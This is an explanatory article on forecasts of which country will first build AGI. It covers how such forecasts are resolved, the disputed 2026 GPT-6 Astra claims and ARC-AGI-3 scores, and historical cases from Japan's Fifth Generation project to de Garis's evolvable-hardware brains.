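# Forecasts of which country will first build AGI, and how they are judged

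## What would count as a country building AGI first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, officials and investors began guessing which country would build one in the 1980s, when no such system existed. People now disagree about whether one exists already. Nearly all guesses today name the United States or China, but Britain is an awkward case because one of the leading laboratories is in London.

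Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers train them by running an enormous amount of calculation on text, images and other data. This amount is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Running the finished model for users also takes compute. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

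A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting programme that the American research organisation RAND has since closed, asked whether an AI-enabled cyber-attack by a state would seriously disrupt infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The crowd of 67 people put the final probability at 4%, and the event did not happen (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, 2025). We can learn little about the crowd's skill from one result, since someone who had said 30% would also have considered the event unlikely. Comparing their skill requires many forecasts and a scoring rule.

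RAND could grade that question only because it had specified in advance which countries counted, who had to attribute the attack and what sort of disruption was enough. Forecasters call these rules resolution criteria. "Which country will build AGI first?" has none until somebody supplies them, and the choice of criteria can affect the answer.

### What counts as AGI

One option is to define AGI by a test score. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains and gave existing models an overall AGI score. Fortune (2026) reports that the best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 57%. By this measure, the first country to build AGI would be the one whose model first reaches the top score.

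OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A model could excel in exams and still not meet this definition, because most jobs require someone to pursue a goal through days of interruptions and corrections.

The easiest test to apply is whether someone claims to have built AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus asked *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* and resolved it No. Question writers like this test because a claim is easy to observe, but a company can make one without building anything new.

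Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by years depending on how it is defined. Metaculus has two long-running questions, one on the first "weakly general" AI system and one on the first "general" system. At one point in 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the weaker version and November 2030 for the stronger. Three years is long enough for another country to take the lead, so forecasters could name one country for the first threshold and another for the second without contradicting themselves.

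By some researchers' definitions, AGI has already been built and the contest is over. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that those models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI long before companies did, disagrees, saying that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet in order to learn. Both men are right about what the models can do, but they disagree about which facts matter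 in judging whether the models are AGI.

### What counts as first

A laboratory can finish training a model, announce it and release it on dates that are months apart. OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, offering it that day to a limited set of organisations and promising it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that within days OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous open problem in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and attributed it to an internal model more capable than Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that later that month OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

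Which country is first could depend on whether the test is training, deployment or announcement. For example, an American laboratory might finish training an AGI in March and hold it back for safety testing, while a Chinese laboratory releases an equally capable open-weight model in June. The United States would be first if training counts, and China would be first if deployment does. If announcement counts, the answer would depend on whether the American laboratory had announced its AGI before the Chinese release.

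A rule based on the training date probably comes closest to what people mean by "build", but it is the hardest to apply because outsiders have only the laboratory's word for what it had and when. Question writers therefore tend to pick a public event. Both Metaculus questions are about when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". On the trading site Manifold, the market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* also has a fallback rule. If nobody has achieved human-level AGI by 2030, whoever has made the most progress wins.

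### What counts as a country

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Alphabet, has its headquarters in California. If Google DeepMind built the first AGI, Britain would count as first if the test were the laboratory's headquarters, and the United States would if the test were ownership. If the test were the location of the data centre, the winner could be a third country. The nationality of the team would probably give no single answer, since laboratories of this size hire from all over the world. The same problem arises with Chinese companies, since one based in Beijing might train its model on rented servers in Southeast Asia.

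Forecasting sites mostly avoid the issue by asking about companies. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) the option is "Alphabet", with no mention of the London laboratory, and the Manifold market offers "Deepmind/Google/Alphabet" as a single answer. This works well enough until someone adds up the company figures to get a US figure. Doing so applies the ownership rule, and the choice of rule matters a lot because Alphabet was the crowd's favourite on the Metaculus question.

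On a stricter reading, a country builds AGI only if its government runs the project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked forecasters and subject experts about a version of this at a workshop. Participants assumed that a level of advanced AI labelled AIR-10 would first appear in the United States by 2035, and estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. IAPS's *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development* reports an average estimate of 34%, with forecasters at 28% and experts at 40%. Participants considered a government-led consortium the most likely form, at 14%, and gave a government laboratory only 4%. On average, then, they thought a private project more likely than a government-led one. For most purposes, "the United States builds AGI first" means that an American company does.

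### Two questions with written rules

Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* appears to be the forecast a reader would want. People on Manifold trade with play money, and the price of a YES share, which stood at 60% in this market, serves as the market's probability.

The rule, however, is that the market resolves YES if *either* country announces AGI and NO if neither has done so by the end of 2030. In symbols, the price estimates

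P(YES) = P(US announces first) + P(China announces first) + P(both announce on the same day).

Ignoring the possibility of a tie, a 60% price is compatible with 59% for the United States and 1% for China, the reverse, or an even split. The price estimates the chance that either country will make an announcement, so quoting it as a 60% chance for one of them is wrong. It is weak evidence even for the combined chance. It came from three traders, and an earlier copy of the Manifold page showed 55%.

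The question could easily be made usable by asking whether the first company to announce AGI by the end of 2030 has its headquarters in China, and cancelling all bets if no company announces it by then. It would also need a rule about subsidiaries, in case the announcement comes from one in London.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote a far more careful rule, and it too leaves the country open. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has* (2025) been achieved within its country by 31 July 2026 was the question, and a Yes required all of the following:

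- a government source had to make the statement in an official capacity
- the statement had to be public and to use the words "Artificial General Intelligence" or "AGI"
- it had to claim the achievement for that government, or for an organisation "based in or affiliated with that country"

An American official who announced that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have met the rule, and so would a Chinese official who said the same of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The rule would not have counted a French minister who congratulated the Americans, an official who said that some system "could be AGI", or one who claimed "superintelligence" without using the required term.

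This is a forecast about political speech. RAND told forecasters that the question would be decided by the declaration, whether or not experts agreed with it, and that they should weigh governments' incentives alongside technical progress. Those incentives are real. The United States had published a plan called *Winning the AI Race* in July 2025, and China had followed three days later with a plan for governing AI worldwide. A government could have declared victory early for prestige, or kept quiet about a real success for security reasons. The word "affiliated" also lets two countries claim the same system. On a natural reading, a British minister and an American one could both have made a qualifying declaration about Google DeepMind.

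### Does AGI already exist?

The launch of GPT-6 Astra made these questions of definition a public dispute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. That Sunday Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived and mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips.

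The most disputed evidence was a score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games that the model has never seen. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it retains between requests. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed usable.

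OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out. Its July post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) held that the official set-up understated what the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. The argument has some merit, because a person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and it seems odd to deny a model the same memory. ARC Prize replies that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

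The choice of harness matters a good deal when comparing scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. TNW also mentions that Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If a perfect score were the test for AGI, it would be hard to say which company had passed it first, or whether the model or the software around it deserved the credit.

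The harness matters little to whether Astra is AGI, though. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. It declined to call Astra AGI even after the 99.9% score, because the benchmark's games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world. OpenAI's own figures also give reason for doubt. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-mathematics benchmark, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a multi-step office workflow. The AutomationBench score is evidence against a claim that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but it isn't conclusive, because benchmark tasks are not a fair sample of the economy.

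The AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test in making their claims, and added that no generally accepted test exists. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called Huang's statement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. By Marcus's count, Astra met one or two of his ten criteria. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Huang, whose company sells the chips, had already made an AGI claim about different software in March, according to TechSpot. Only days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Demis Hassabis also has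 a stake, since he runs a rival lab, Google DeepMind. A month after the launch, he still put AGI two to three years away in an interview described in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

Huang's view implies that the United States has already built AGI, while Hassabis's implies that no country has. Manifold's rule accepts a credible announcement from an established technology company even if scientists dispute it, but the announcement must be official. Brockman gave a personal opinion at a company briefing, and the launch materials made no formal claim, so someone would have to decide whether his statement counts. The case clearly fails RAND's rule, because neither man speaks for a government and the deadline had passed five weeks earlier.

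## Which countries were named in the past, and what happened?

### Japan's Fifth Generation

In the early 1980s Japan was the favourite. Its government announced in October 1981 that it would spend ten years developing a "fifth generation" of computers that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, draw inferences and make decisions. The ambition was much the same as AGI, though the term did not exist yet. The government planned to put in about $450 million and expected industry to match or double it. In April 1982 it launched a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to run the project.

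The forecast that Japan would win came from two Americans, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum led one of the main groups working on expert systems, programs that capture specialists' knowledge so that other people can use it. In *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) predicted that the new technology would give Japan an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", perhaps by the mid-1990s.

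They pointed out that Japan had a national plan and the United States did not. Japan also had little land and few natural resources, so it had to make its living from knowledge, and its schools and newspapers suggested that its people took knowledge seriously. They thought national pride would help too, because the Japanese wanted to show that they could do more than copy.

When they visited ICOT in August 1982, they found forty researchers sharing long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals to a remote machine. They admitted that it didn't look like the site of a revolution. But the director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, impressed them. He had been furious at a two-year schedule for the first hardware and told his staff to try for eighteen months. They also mentioned a minority of researchers, on loan from sceptical companies, who thought the project far too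 ambitious. Most of this is evidence about determination, and very little of it indicates whether anyone knew how to build the machines.

The book was also a plea for an American programme, from which Feigenbaum's own field stood to gain. In a New York Times review, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) described it as pointing "with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a better forecast. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he assessed two parts of the project separately. ICOT wanted to build parallel computers for logic programming, in which the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. McCarthy considered this straightforward engineering and had little doubt that it would work. But he thought machines with common sense would need fundamental discoveries, which "cannot be scheduled in advance".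 Common sense was his speciality, so when he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on it and learned that nobody was.

Both halves of his forecast held up. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) evaluated the results after ten years in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*. ICOT's hardware and software had reached the planned speed range, 150 million logical inferences per second. But Feigenbaum reported that the applications never got beyond demonstrations and that the Japanese computer makers became disenchanted, partly because ICOT relied entirely on Prolog, a programming language outside the mainstream. Shapiro (1992), who had believed in the approach from the start, concluded that ICOT had shown that it was practical but had not shown that it was better than the alternatives.

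In June 1992 the Japanese government offered to give the Fifth Generation project's software to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners. The New York Times put the project's cost at $400 million, in a report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. Fuchi, who led the project, said that people had first criticised him for being reckless and now criticised him for missing such grand goals.

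Some evaluators judged the project more favourably. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called it a major success because of its effect on Japanese software research and on how governments elsewhere organised joint projects. He also argued that Japan had no alternative to logic when it chose it, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". This is a fair defence of the Japanese planners, but it makes Feigenbaum and McCorduck's forecast look worse, because they were confident about who would win before the technique that eventually mattered was an option.

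Their forecast of national leadership failed. Feigenbaum himself presented some of the evidence in February 1994, in a panel's comparison of the two countries. The panel found that the United States still led in basic research on expert systems, while Japan had caught up in applications and was better at integrating them with other software, according to Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.* Japan had done well, but parity in one kind of software fell far short of an unequivocal advantage over the world.

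American companies responded to the warning by forming a research consortium in Texas, and the Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent systems. I don't think the forecast can be defended by arguing that these efforts kept it from coming true, because they don't explain why Japan's own computer makers did not want what ICOT had built.

### De Garis and the artificial brain

Hugo de Garis changed the country in his forecasts as he moved his laboratory from one country to another. In 1996 he ran the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. In a statement quoted in *de Garis brain project* (Broderick, 1996), he expected to have an artificial brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. He planned to build it from small neural networks of about 100 neurons each, which implied about ten million networks. Special hardware would produce the networks by simulated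 evolution.

He later worked in Belgium and the United States, and by 2008 he was directing what he called the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University in China. He now planned an artificial brain with 15,000 networks, less than a six-hundredth of the number implied by his target for 2001.

De Garis did not scale back his forecasts about the industry in the same way. His 2008 paper, *The Artilect War*, predicted that rival nations would set up brain-building institutions, much as they had set up space agencies, and that brain building would become the world's largest industry. He also expected China to overtake the United States as the century's dominant power, and thought that neither country's defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent robot soldiers. Most of the paper is about a war later this century that would kill billions, fought over whether to build machines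 far more intelligent than people.

The next year, de Garis presented a paper at AGI-09, a research conference near Washington. Wood (2009), in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*, quotes him as expecting the industry to be the world's biggest by about 2030, selling households robots to babysit, walk the dog and wash the dishes. De Garis urged China to aim to dominate this industry, citing its huge population and an average growth rate three times that of the United States. This was a recommendation as much as a forecast, and he directed the project that would have benefited from it.

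*The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) puts the project's budget at 10.5 million yuan for 2008 to 2011, which was about $1.5 million at the time, or less than half of one percent of what Japan's Fifth Generation project cost. A reader of Wood's blog noticed the resemblance between the two projects within weeks. He remembered reading Feigenbaum and McCorduck as a teenager and envying the Japanese, and wondered which rising power would launch the next such project in another 25 years.

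De Garis retired in 2010, a year before the project was due to end, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia. The 2030 date of his forecast has not passed. A generous grader might eventually give him some credit if AI becomes the world's largest industry, but his forecast was about evolved brains in household robots, and no large industry makes those.

China later invested in brain research related to AI. *China AI Brain Research*, a review of that work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that some of the scientists involved hope it will eventually lead to AGI, but that nothing in the material reviewed pointed to an imminent breakthrough. One of these later efforts, led by Mu-Ming Poo at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is also called the China Brain Project, so it is easy to mistake for a continuation of de Garis's project.

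### "Will China Build AGI First?"

The most careful of the early forecasts was *Will China Build AGI First?* (Goertzel, 2009), whose answer was a conditional yes. Ben Goertzel, an American AGI researcher, had spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, running a summer school and working with de Garis's group. He was hardly a neutral observer, since he had co-written the first report on the China-Brain Project, was discussing research funding with Chinese universities, and told his readers that he was considering moving to China for at least part of each year.

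He listed seven factors in China's favour and four against. The table sets each of them beside what has happened since.

| Goertzel's factor, 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|
| *For:* the economy was growing despite the world recession | It kept growing, though more slowly |
| *For:* students and researchers worked long hours | They still do, but so do their American rivals |
| *For:* universities taught advanced mathematics and algorithm theory very well | This held up best, since Chinese universities now train researchers who build models near the frontier |
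| *For:* China wanted advanced technology for practical use and national prestige | The government adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI |
| *For:* Chinese funders had no "AI winter", a period of disillusion with the field, to make them wary | American investors got over their wariness in the 2010s, which removed the advantage |
| *For:* the central government could move resources quickly | It did so, but private companies built the leading models |
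| *For:* highly educated labour was cheap | This came to matter less as spending shifted from salaries to computers |
| *Against:* university education was too narrow for an interdisciplinary subject | Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, needed less breadth than he expected |
| *Against:* China had no large, advanced software industry and so little experience of managing complex projects | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others supplied it |
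| *Against:* staff often hesitated to share ideas or criticise those of superiors | This varies between employers, as he said at the time |
| *Against:* travel and internet restrictions cut researchers off | The internet restrictions remain, but Chinese researchers read and publish internationally |

People still argue from Goertzel's point about central government, and he was right that Beijing could direct resources at AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a city where developers are exposing AI systems to real-world problems in the hope that general intelligence will emerge. State funding gave China more AI research, but it did not put the state's own projects in the lead. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that attracted the most attention abroad, grew out of a hedge fund.

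Goertzel thought the obstacles on his list were mostly organisational, and that foreigners could fix them. Experienced AGI researchers from abroad would bring interdisciplinary teaching, modern software management and the habits of research groups in which juniors can contradict seniors. They would also attract other foreign visitors and encourage Chinese students to travel. He added that Chinese universities gave foreigners more freedom than Chinese colleagues to disrupt established routines. His argument did not assume that China lacked good ideas. He believed that no country had a monopoly on talent, so whichever country could build an international research community would probably build AGI first.

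He therefore concluded that China might leap ahead if it attracted enough foreign AGI experts. He saw four obstacles to recruiting them:

- Salaries were comfortable by local standards but low by international ones.
- Spouses would struggle to find work.
- Some people disliked the system of government, which blocked the very blog he was writing on.
- Some would fear for their careers at a university nobody abroad had heard of.

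He also explained in advance why his forecast might fail, which few forecasters do. If China did not take the lead, he wrote, it would be because its way of recruiting and retaining foreigners had proved too alien for a critical mass of them to build up.

Seventeen years later, foreign experts have not come in large numbers and China does not lead. This appears to fit Goertzel's forecast but not his explanation, because China came close to the lead without them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that nobody who built the company's V2 model had returned from overseas. Liang has an interest in presenting DeepSeek's success as home-grown, and an outside count did find some overseas experience. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked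 outside China, while about a quarter had some American affiliation. Even so, few of these researchers were foreign experts of the kind Goertzel thought essential.

Goertzel underestimated the students he had just been teaching, although he rated them more highly than some of his readers did. One commenter, who had managed operations for an outsourcing company in China, told him that good programmers were very hard to find there and that creativity was a big weakness. Goertzel replied that he had also thought the graduate students uncreative at first, but once he got to know them, he found that most were just shy about sharing their ideas.

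None of his eleven factors covers computing hardware, which is a larger gap. The omission was reasonable in 2009, because Goertzel's own approach, OpenCog, combined several kinds of algorithm and seemed to need ideas and programmers. Once progress came to depend on training very large neural networks, access to advanced chips became a possible bottleneck, and the United States began restricting China's access in 2022.

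By 2025 Goertzel no longer named a single favourite, and he thought AGI was only a couple of years away. Koetsier, in *Global Superintelligence Arms Race*, reports that Goertzel saw four main competitors: US government interests, the large American technology companies, China with its technology companies, and open-source communities, which belong to no country. Goertzel prefers the open-source communities. In 2009 he had insisted that his work with de Garis be open source, so that no government would own the result.

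### What AGI researchers expected in 2009

A survey by Seth Baum and colleagues gives some evidence of what others in De Garis and Goertzel's small community believed. They surveyed 21 people at the AGI-09 conference, 17 of them actively doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant put the chance of an AI passing a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, at 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts notes that people who attend a conference on AGI are probably more optimistic than most about how soon it will arrive.

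Participants also considered what would happen if the field received $100 billion in extra funding (or $1 billion, since some questionnaires had a typo). Their predicted dates moved by only a few years. That could still decide a race in which the runner-up is only months behind, so the small shift doesn't refute Goertzel's point about Chinese state resources. The survey didn't ask which country would come first, but it did ask how likely a bad outcome was if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. No Chinese builder was on the list, even though the conference programme included de Garis's talk.

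A strong majority thought "integrative designs" such as OpenCog, which combine several methods, were a better route to human-level AI than narrower technical approaches. Goertzel probably worried about narrow degrees and project management because he shared this belief. It also mattered for the country forecasts because different methods depend on different national strengths.

### Counting projects by country

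Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, later tried to count AGI projects rather than rely on impressions. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. Most were in the United States, and almost all, including every large one, were in the United States or an allied country. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the count and found 72, of which 32 were led from the United States, five from China and four from Britain.

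There are good reasons not to turn these counts into odds, and the survey does not do so. The conversion would give the United States about 44% and China 7%.

The total depended heavily on which sources were searched. The second survey added Crunchbase, a directory of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, not 45. The searches were also mainly in English, so they may well have missed Chinese projects.

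The census also counted each project once regardless of size, although the largest had over a hundred times as many personnel as the smallest. The Chinese entries included Baidu's research arm and He4o, a GitHub project led by Jia Xiaogang. The four projects classed as large were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, so a forecaster who counted only large projects would have favoured Switzerland.

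Fitzgerald and colleagues' most damaging choice was to exclude projects that did only deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such projects to examine individually, and they would have dominated the results. But deep learning was the technique behind nearly every later frontier model. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Alibaba and Amazon carefully and found no AGI project at either. Alibaba went on to build Qwen, one of the best-known families of open-weight models. Anthropic and DeepSeek, which would also matter a great deal, did not exist yet.

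The surveys correctly placed the largest serious efforts in the United States and Britain. They also give a reason to doubt that state projects would decide which country builds AGI first. The only two projects based entirely within a government were both Chinese, and neither went on to produce a leading model. The United States and China also looked less like rivals than they do now. Americans took part in six of the nine projects in which China had a role, and Fitzgerald and colleagues saw the relationship as "more cooperative than competitive".

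### Forecasts with dates, 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. The plan's intermediate goals were to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some areas by 2025. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* rightly calls the plan aspirational, because a government sets a target to prompt officials and companies to act, and may not think it likely to be met. The plan also covered AI theory, technology and applications in general, so China could meet its target without building AGI.

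Four months later Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Alphabet, presented much the same timetable as a forecast. He told a Center for a New American Security conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. Like Feigenbaum, he was arguing for an American national strategy and worked in the industry it would support.

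Two of Schmidt's three dates have passed. He didn't say how to measure catching up, so whether he was right depends on the measure used. Judged by the most capable models, he was wrong about 2020. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 that summer, and Chinese developers announced models of similar size only the following year. He was also wrong about 2025, when Chinese models were close behind but the best ones were still American. His forecasts would look better if judged by the number of research papers published, where China was already very strong. Schmidt seems to have abandoned the timetable, since he told Bloomberg in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead. His forecast for 2030 is still open, as is the Chinese government's target.

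Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, resigned in 2021 in protest at the slow pace of change in the Pentagon. That October he told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in fifteen to twenty years, and that the contest was "already a done deal". He complained that Google was reluctant to work with the Pentagon, and that Americans held long debates about AI ethics while Chinese companies had to work with their government and invested heavily.

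He was talking about AI and cyber capabilities in military hands, where outsiders can check very little. "Already a done deal" soon proved wrong as a claim about who could build the most capable systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen months later, and Chinese companies spent the following year trying to match it. Even if his complaint about procurement was entirely correct, it provides little evidence about AGI, because a country's military can be slow to adopt AI while its companies lead in building it. The longer-range part of his forecast can be checked between 2036 and 2041.

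## What did evolvable hardware achieve?

De Garis's hopes for China depended on evolvable hardware, reconfigurable circuits designed by simulated evolution instead of an engineer. He expected it to produce brains too complicated for anyone to design by hand. Researchers did evolve some small circuits that worked, one of them in a very odd way, but nobody demonstrated anything close to the brains he had planned.

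### How a circuit can evolve

A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates natural selection. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes a simple version in which each candidate solution is a string of 0s and 1s called a chromosome. The program starts with random strings, tries each one on the problem and gives it a score called its fitness. It deletes the low scorers and copies the high scorers, flipping a few bits at random (mutation) and sometimes splicing the strings of two parents (crossover). Most mutations are harmful, but occasionally one helps, and the descendants of that string take over the population.

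A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that software can rewire. It has a grid of small logic cells, and a memory on the chip sets what each cell computes and which neighbouring cells it takes input from. Engineers like being able to correct a mistake by loading new bits. FPGAs also suit genetic algorithms, because the memory's contents are already a string of 0s and 1s. Thompson (1995) proposed treating that string as the chromosome, so that a robot's control circuit could evolve according to how well the robot behaved.

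One cycle of evolvable hardware goes like this:

1. Generate a population of bit strings, each of which encodes a circuit.
2. Load one string into the chip, which then becomes that circuit.
3. Feed in test signals, measure the output and convert it into a score.
4. Do the same for every other string.
5. Keep the best, recombine and mutate them to make the next generation, and go back to step 2.

Because the scores come from a real chip, not a simulation, the search can use any physical property of the silicon, including those the chip's designers tried to hide.

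### Thompson's tone detector

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex carried out the field's best-known experiment in 1996. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a few timing components, but he allowed neither. The search could use only 100 cells, a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the tones are about 100,000 times longer. Thompson wrote in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) that many people had thought the task would not be possible.

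Each circuit took 1,800 bits to encode, or 18 per cell, and the population was 50. Every circuit heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an instrument added up its output voltage over each burst. Its fitness was proportional to

|k₁ × (total output for 1 kHz) − k₂ × (total output for 10 kHz)|.

The bars mean that only the size of the difference counted, so either tone could produce the high voltage. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that just passed its input through would score zero. Without these constants, the search got stuck on such circuits. In earlier attempts, he had recorded only whether the output was above the chip's threshold for a logical 1, and those attempts failed because slight improvements did not raise the score.

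The best circuit in each generation survived unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. At the start, no circuit showed any ability, and the top scorer put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input. By generation 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that made no sense as digital logic. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope at generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Testing 50 circuits for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about two weeks, and the whole run took two to three, while Thompson worked on something else.

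To find out which parts of the circuit mattered, Thompson then clamped cells, fixing their outputs at a constant value. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to remain free. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Clamping one cell severely harmed performance, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

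The circuit kept time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced during evolution. Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At both extremes, the output began to flicker.

He also worried that the circuit might depend on the particular chip. The test he reported used a different region of the same chip, although people often cite the experiment as proof that an evolved circuit fails on a second chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% in the new region, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again. This is good evidence that the circuit was sensitive to small physical differences and that a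 little more evolution could adapt it to them.

### The CAM-Brain Machine

De Garis planned to evolve tens of thousands of circuits and join them into a brain. His tool was the CAM-Brain Machine, built by Michael Korkin's company Genobyte in Colorado. CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together at each time step, based on their own states and their neighbours'.

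In this machine, a neural network grew inside a cube of cells, 24 on each side. The chromosome determined where the neurons went and gave every cell six bits, one for each face, to steer the growth. Each neuron grew axons, which carried signals away, and dendrites, which brought them in, through the neighbouring cells. Where an axon ran into a dendrite, the two connected. After a few hundred ticks, the cube was full and signalling began. Each signal was a single bit that raised or lowered a neuron's counter, and the neuron fired when the counter passed a threshold.

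The hardware was built for speed. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) calculated that an earlier machine from MIT could take 69 minutes to evolve one module, so a brain with 10,000 modules would need 500 days. The CAM-Brain Machine had 72 FPGAs working in parallel and could evolve a module in about a second, growing and testing tens of thousands of candidate networks in that time.

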